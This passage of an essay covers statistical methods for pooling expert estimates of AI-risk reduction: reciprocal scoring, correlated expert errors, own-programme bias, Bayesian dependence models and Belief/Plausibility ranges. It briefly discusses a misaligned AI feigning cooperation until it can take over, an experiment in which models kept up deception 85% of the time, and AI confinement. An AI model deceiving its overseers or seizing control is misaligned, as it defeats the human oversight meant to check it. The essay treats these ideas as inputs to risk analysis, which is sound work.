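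| Policy | Median estimate of deaths prevented in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Mask mandate, stay-at-home order and free masks together | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 22,250 |
| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 |
| Free masks for everyone | 16,500 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 |
| A million contact tracers | 8,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 |
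| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 |

The two teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. They also allowed for overlap between policies, since their separate estimates for the three policies in the bundle add up to 64,750 prevented deaths, about a third more than they expected from the bundle. A panel on AI could estimate the effects of combinations of safety programmes in the same way.

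Nobody can check these estimates directly, but later research supported the forecasters' low ranking of contact tracing and bans on large gatherings. The forecasters ranked stay-at-home orders first among the single policies, but several studies found only weak evidence for them, though the order the forecasters considered was stricter than most American ones.

The baselines were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 285,000 deaths, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was about 110,000 and the 95th percentile was 300,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. If a mask mandate prevents a fixed share of deaths, a forecaster who underestimates the 2020 baseline by a quarter will also underestimate the lives saved by a quarter.

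### When both groups are wrong

The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement even when everyone is wrong. Two teams that share a mistaken belief about alignment will match each other and collect their prizes. Of the 19 pandemic forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported estimates that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average. Seven also said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate.

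In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues accept that agreement may reflect shared misconceptions, and that the problem is especially severe for estimates of what a policy would achieve. They propose connecting those estimates to checkable forecasts. Before judging policies, teams would compete to write explanations that improve each other's near-term forecasts. An explanation earns credit equal to the reduction in squared error, and loses credit if it persuades people of something false. For example, an explanation that moves a forecaster from 60% to 80% on an event that then happens earns 0.4² − 0.2² = 0.12.

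The teams would then use the best explanations to estimate each policy's effect at every branch of a conditional tree, and predict the other team's estimates. If they disagreed, they could read each other's reasons and try again. The researchers would also look for inconsistencies, for example by presenting a $10 billion asteroid-monitoring system once as existing spending and once as a new proposal. A team that values it more when it already exists may be favouring the status quo.

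Rewarding explanations that improve short-term forecasts is a good way to discourage forecasters from being lazy or arguing for whatever they like. It does less to address the concern that they may all be wrong about the policy, because an explanation that improves forecasts of next year's AI capabilities can still be mistaken about what alignment research would achieve. Karger and colleagues suggest that having teams predict each other's estimates could lead to a policy that reduces a 10% risk by 2.4 percentage points instead of 2, but they call such figures guesswork.

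### Choosing the two groups

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with the other group's median, but it doesn't remove an expert's outside stake in the answer. If the expert from the earlier example, who gains $2,000 times the reported probability, expects that median to be 5%, the best report is still 15%. If members of both groups have the same stake, each will want to report 10 points more than the other group, and the only stable answer is 100%. Programme staff therefore shouldn't make up either group.

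The funder should still collect evidence from AI company staff and give it to both groups, because reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to ignore anything the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will probably find the same information. If each person has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, a team of 50 will miss it only 0.5% of the time. But a panel of eight would miss it 43% of the time, and nobody outside an AI company can find its unpublished results by searching.

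The method also works badly if forecasters can guess the other group's answer from its reputation. The answers of well-known alignment researchers or well-known sceptics would be easy to predict without any research. Karger and colleagues prefer superforecasters, partly because their views are harder to guess. For AI, it is less clear who the skilled forecasters are. A commenter in the forum thread *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty* says that identifying accurate forecasters on AI questions is still a big challenge.

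## Correcting for errors that experts share

Reciprocal scoring can't detect a mistake that both groups make, and averaging can't remove it. Suppose 20 experts estimate how much of the AI risk a programme would eliminate. Errors particular to each expert tend to cancel in the average. But an error that the whole panel shares, perhaps because everyone trusts the same misleading experiment, stays in the average however many experts join.

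### Twenty experts who are worth two

Suppose every expert's error has the same variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of $\rho$. This is the case if a fraction $\rho$ of each expert's error variance comes from the common part. The average of $n$ answers then has an error variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

With independent experts the variance would be $\sigma^2$ divided by their number, so the panel is worth

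$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent experts. This *effective number* can never exceed $1/\rho$:

| Correlation between errors | 5 experts | 20 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, 20 experts provide as much information as 1.9 independent experts, and recruiting another 80 adds almost nothing. Clemen and Winkler (1985) call such upper limits on information "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) explain geometrically why one more correlated expert usually adds very little in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*.

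Disagreement among experts reflects only their personal errors, so it doesn't reveal the errors they share. Suppose the personal and shared errors each have a standard deviation of 7 points, which makes the correlation between any two experts' errors 0.5, and the panel's average is 12%. An analyst who sees that the answers have a standard deviation of 7 points and assumes the errors are independent will calculate a 90% range of about 9% to 15%, but the correct range is about 0% to 24%.

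Correlation between experts' errors can also change the best estimate. Winkler (1981) modelled this in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* and found that the combined distribution was quite sensitive to the degree of dependence. Suppose two experts put a programme's effect at 8% and 14%, with typical errors of 5 and 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the best estimate is 9.2%. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 8%. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 6%, below both answers, because the less accurate expert's higher answer suggests that a shared error has pushed both answers up. A funder would need to be very sure of the correlation before accepting an estimate below both experts' answers.

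### Where the shared evidence comes from

Lohn points out that two experts who have read the same articles about AI risk are not independent. Most people who study the subject follow the same test results, read the same company reports and know the same famous arguments. No one outside the companies has seen their unpublished results. Many safety researchers have held the same few fellowships and depend on the same few funders.

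In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated AI progress. An analyst who had treated the two groups' doubts as independent confirmation of each other would have been badly misled.

Nobody can calculate the correlation between experts' errors in estimating what preparation would achieve, because that would require knowing the true effect. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and panels in other fields have sometimes shown less dependence than statisticians expected. The analyst should therefore report the result for several correlations.

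The choice of whom to add to the panel also matters. Suppose a panel has 18 safety researchers and two economists, all equally accurate, whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 within each profession and 0.2 between them. A plain average of their estimates is about as accurate as an average from 1.4 independent experts. Averaging within each profession first, then giving the two averages equal weight, raises the equivalent number of independent experts to 1.9. This makes better use of what the panel knows, though it looks unfair because each economist counts nine times as much as each safety researcher.

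### A term for one's own programme

Staff who rate their own programme may share an error that outsiders don't have. With enough ratings, the analyst can estimate how much higher people rate their own programme than other people do. Let $y_{ij}$ be expert $i$'s estimate of the relative risk reduction from programme $j$:

$$y_{ij} = \theta_j + a_i + \beta\, o_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the programme's effect, $a_i$ is the expert's optimism about all programmes, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random noise. $o_{ij}$ is 1 if the programme is the expert's own and 0 otherwise, so $\beta$ is the extra effect that experts attribute to their own programmes.

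Suppose the staff of two programmes give these average ratings:

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| A's staff | 30% | 10% |
| B's staff | 15% | 25% |

Each team rates its own programme 15 points higher than the other team does. If $\beta$ is the same for both teams and their general optimism averages zero, the only solution without noise is $\beta = 15$ points, $\theta_A = 15\%$, $\theta_B = 10\%$ and no difference in general optimism. Four ratings are just enough to determine these four unknowns, so a real study would need ratings from several people on each team to estimate the noise as well.

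Here the analyst would get the same effects by ignoring own-programme ratings. The model does better than that when teams differ in general optimism. In the earlier example with three teams, leaving out own-programme ratings gave averages of 4%, 8% and 8%, which differed only because one team was more generous to its rivals. The model adjusts for that team's general optimism and gives all three programmes 6.7%.

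The assumption that optimism averages zero is important because no analysis of the panel's own answers can find an error that affects all of them equally. If both teams overrate every programme by 5 points, the true effects are 10% and 5%, but the ratings are the same as they would be if optimism did average zero.

Even the ranking of A and B depends on assuming that the two teams favour their own work equally. Suppose A's staff add 20 points to their own programme and B's staff add 10, while A's staff are otherwise 5 points less optimistic than B's. Both programmes could then have an effect of 12.5% and still receive the ratings in the table. The analyst can easily check this by asking both teams to rate a third programme that neither runs. If their ratings are similar, the teams are probably about equally optimistic in general, which supports the original solution.

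### Bias or inside knowledge

The model shows that staff rate their own programme 15 points higher, but not why. If the excess is bias, the effects are 15% and 10%. If the staff know something that the other team doesn't, the effects are nearer 30% and 25%. Let $k$ be the share of the excess that reflects knowledge:

$$\text{effect of A} = 15\% + 15k \qquad\qquad \text{effect of B} = 10\% + 15k$$

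with $15k$ in percentage points. Every value of $k$ from 0 to 1 fits the ratings equally well, and a thousand more ratings from the same two teams wouldn't change that. If the share differs between the teams, the order of the programmes can change too. With pure bias at A and pure knowledge at B, A's effect is 15% and B's is 25%.

The analyst can narrow the range with a *prior*, a probability distribution for $k$ based on other evidence, such as how staff and outsiders have judged similar programmes. For example, a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 4, which has a mean of one third, gives a mean effect of 20% for A (90% range 16% to 25%) and 15% for B (90% range 11% to 20%). Because the ratings contain no information about $k$, these ranges depend entirely on the prior. The analyst should therefore publish the prior and show how the results change under a different one.

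People with no programme can supply some of the missing evidence if they see what the staff see. Suppose outsiders first rate A at 15% and B at 10%, then read both teams' unpublished results and raise their ratings to 18% and 13%. At least 3 points of the excess look like knowledge. The other 12 points could be bias or knowledge that is hard to write down. If the funder thinks at most a quarter of those 12 points is knowledge, the range for A narrows from 15–30% to 18–21%, and the range for B from 10–25% to 13–16%.

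### Bayesian models of dependence

A Bayesian analyst treats the experts' answers as data about the true effect $x$:

$$P(x \mid \text{answers}) \propto P(\text{answers} \mid x)\, P(x)$$

Dependence between the experts affects $P(\text{answers} \mid x)$, the probability that they would give this combination of answers if the true effect were $x$. An analyst who multiplies a separate probability for each expert counts shared evidence more than once. Hartley and French (2020) note in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement* that early Bayesian models treated experts as interchangeable and ignored how well calibrated they were. Those models often produced very narrow, overconfident results.

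Cooke's classical model takes a weighted average of the experts' probability curves, so agreement among experts doesn't make the combined curve narrower than their own. If twenty experts give identical curves, the average is that same curve. But if 15 of the 20 share an error, it still affects 15 of the curves in the average. The weights don't correct for this, because each expert's weight depends only on that expert's own performance.

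In *Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts* (2021), Hartley and French propose a different way to use the same seed questions. A computer first groups experts who answered them similarly. The analyst then fits a curve to each expert's quantiles and stretches it if the expert has been overconfident. For example, stretching Expert A's range of 0% to 43% by half around a median of 19% gives about −10% to 55%. The model then combines the experts within each group before combining the groups, so a large group of like-minded experts counts for less than the same number of experts who think differently from one another.

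Hartley and French tried this on a study of Icelandic volcanoes, in which 14 experts answered eight seed questions. The true values fell outside the experts' 90% ranges 64% of the time. The classical model gave all the weight to three experts, while the Bayesian model used all 14, in three groups of four and two groups of one. The two methods' medians were similar, but the Bayesian ranges were wider and sometimes included impossible values. One range for a number of volcanic fissures had a lower limit of −25, because nothing in the stretching kept counts from going negative. The analyst can cut off such values, and would have to do the same for risk reductions above 100%.

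A comparison of the Bayesian and classical models on 28 past studies used some seed questions to build each model and others to test it. The Bayesian model had the better average calibration score in 20 studies, and the classical model was more informative in 26. The classical model had the higher product of calibration and information in 1,794 of 2,706 tests, and the Bayesian model in the other 912.

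A funder worried about overconfidence might still prefer the Bayesian model. But the comparison doesn't show that allowing for dependence improved its calibration, because stretching the ranges could have done so by itself. Hartley and French leave testing the model without the stretching to later research. Grouping experts by similar answers also puts those who all know the right answer together, while someone who is wrong in an unusual way gets a separate group and more influence. Stretching that person's range reduces the damage but may leave the median wrong.

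Analysts can also look for dependence in the answers to the target questions. Merrick, van Dorp and Singh built a Bayesian model that estimates the dependence among experts from their responses, and applied it to judgements about ferry safety in Washington State. This method doesn't need seed questions. But when experts agree on a target question, they may share an error or all be right, and the analyst can't tell which without a known answer.

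### Why questions about capabilities would miss the bias

Hartley and French acknowledge that grouping experts by their seed answers works only if the seed questions are in the same domain as the target question. Experts who think alike about rare genetic conditions in hamsters may not think alike about bolts in a suspension bridge.

Questions about AI capabilities have this problem on a panel about preparation. No expert's programme determines the longest task that the best AI model will complete next year, so $o_{ij}$ is zero for every answer and the term with $\beta$ disappears. An expert could have a perfect calibration score on such questions and still add 15 points to an estimate of their own programme. Neither the classical model's weights nor the Bayesian model's stretching would correct this. The computer would probably group the experts by how fast they think AI is advancing, which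 may have little to do with who pays them.

To estimate $\beta$ from seed questions, the analyst must ask people about both their own work and other people's. Suppose A's staff forecast that their monitoring tool will catch 70% of misbehaving models in a coming trial, and B's staff forecast 55%. If the tool catches 61%, then 6 of the 15 points by which A's forecast exceeded B's were justified, and $k$ for this question is 40%. Applying that $k$ to the earlier ratings would put A's effect at 21% and B's at 16%. One trial is far too little evidence, so the analyst would need many such forecasts about both teams' work. Staff who predict their own experiments well may still exaggerate how much those experiments will help the world, but the seed questions would at least replace some of the guesswork in the prior.

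### One curve or several

The experts may still disagree after these corrections. A funder can put a single pooled curve straight into a cost comparison, but the curve can hide a disagreement that would change the decision.

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) examine a disagreement between Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom thinks a misaligned AI might cooperate until it is strong enough to take over, while Goertzel expects it to reveal its bad values before it learns to deceive people. Bostrom also thinks it is much harder to give an AI good values, and that an AI will tend to keep whatever values it has. Goertzel suspects that very intelligent minds may converge on similar values.

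Baum and colleagues use a *fault tree*, a diagram of the events that would have to occur for a catastrophe to happen. Theirs has six events, and they set three of them to 100% for convenience. They estimated the other probabilities themselves from what the two men had written, then chose how much weight to give each man's position:

| Event | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom |
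|---|---|---|---|
| People fail to contain the AI | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| People fail to give it safe goals | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| It doesn't give itself safe goals | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| Catastrophe | 51% | 10% | |

Averaging each row with these weights and multiplying the results gives a risk of about 25%. Equal weights give 26%, but an equal average of the two experts' final figures gives 31%. These last two results differ because the first method treats the three disputes as separate, so that Bostrom can be right about one and wrong about another, while the second assumes that one man is right about all three. Dependence between the disputes therefore affects the estimate even with only two experts.

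The tree makes it easy to update one judgement at a time. Baum and colleagues gave Bostrom's view of deception little weight because the AI systems of 2017 were far from able to outwit people. Lohn cites a later experiment in which AI models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time. Raising the weight in the first row from 10% to 90% in response would increase the overall risk only from 25% to 29%, because the two positions differ by 10 percentage points on that event.

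Separate results for each expert are most useful when the funder is considering a safeguard. Baum and colleagues discuss *confinement*, or cutting an AI off from the outside world. It makes the AI easier to contain, but may give it less chance to learn human values. Suppose confinement reduces the chance of a containment failure by a fifth and raises the chance that people fail to give the AI safe goals by 10 percentage points. The risk then falls from 51% to 46% on Bostrom's figures and stays at 10% on Goertzel's. The pooled risk falls by about 1.4 points, which matches neither expert's result and hides the disagreement that the funder needs to settle.

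Baum and colleagues stress that they made their estimates quickly, for illustration, and that both men could be wrong. They think 25% is probably too high, because a careful estimate would put at least one of the three remaining events below 100%. The tree can also introduce a shared error, since everyone who uses it assumes that catastrophe follows the same path. A panel could reduce this danger by letting each group of experts draw its own tree, though the results would be harder to compare.

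### Ranges instead of a single probability

Lohn argues that a single probability mixes up two kinds of uncertainty. If you have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six. Lohn calls the lower number *Belief* and the upper number *Plausibility*, and the gap between them is due to ignorance about the other three sides.

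For AI, an expert would divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen ($C$), certainty that it won't ($N$) and ignorance ($I$). Then

$$\text{Belief} = C \qquad\qquad \text{Plausibility} = C + I$$

Lohn calculates the corresponding probability as $C/(C+N)$, where $C$ is the expert's degree of belief for and $N$ the degree of belief against. An expert who gives a probability of 25% could therefore mean 25% for and 75% against, with no ignorance, or 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. A government might respond to the first answer by paying for safeguards and to the second by paying for research.

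This approach also shows that an analyst who mistakes shared evidence for independent evidence can understate the experts' ignorance. In one of Lohn's examples, one expert assigns 4.5% to catastrophe, 25.5% to no catastrophe and 70% to ignorance, while a second assigns 6%, 24% and 70%. If their evidence is independent, a standard formula called *Dempster's rule* reduces their combined ignorance to about 50%. If they have read the same articles, Lohn recommends *logarithmic pooling*, which is a little like averaging and leaves ignorance at 70%.

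The difference becomes extreme on a large panel. Suppose 20 experts each assign 5% to catastrophe, 25% to no catastrophe and 70% to ignorance. Logarithmic pooling returns the same three numbers, so the Plausibility of catastrophe is 75%. Dempster's rule gives 99% belief that there will be no catastrophe and a Plausibility of catastrophe under 1%. Each expert claimed to know very little, and the near-certainty comes entirely from the analyst's assumption that their evidence was independent.

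The choice of formula affects the result even when experts are independent. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's judgment is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that nothing will happen, Dempster's rule gives 4%. In the second case, *Yager's rule*, which counts conflict between experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn admits that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them.

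In *Expert Judgement in Risk and Decision Analysis* (2021), Hanea, Nane and colleagues say that no other way of quantifying uncertainty is as powerful as probability or has as much theoretical and empirical support. Hartley and French are more open to the alternatives, which they think suit problems whose basic structure is very uncertain. AI catastrophe fits that description well, since experts disagree about which events would lead to it.

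The main difficulty for a funder is that these ranges don't show how much a programme changes the risk. Suppose Belief and Plausibility are 5% and 75% without the programme, and 4% and 70% with it. Even if these figures are limits on the probability, which Lohn says is not always so, the programme could lower the risk by up to 71 percentage points or raise it by up to 65. The experts may be quite sure that the programme helps, but to show that, they would have to give a range for the reduction itself.

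The funder may not have to choose a number inside that range, as with the separate curves for sceptics and concerned experts. Suppose programme A would remove between 15% and 30% of the risk. If it is worth its price when it removes 12%, the funder can support it. If it must remove 25% to be worth its price, the decision depends on whether A's staff are right, and a pooled estimate of 20% would hide this. The analyst should therefore publish separate curves for staff, informed outsiders and any groups that disagree about AI, alongside the pooled curve and the assumed correlation. Lohn's questions about the strength of the evidence for and against are also worth asking, because they take little time and show which experts are confident and which are guessing.
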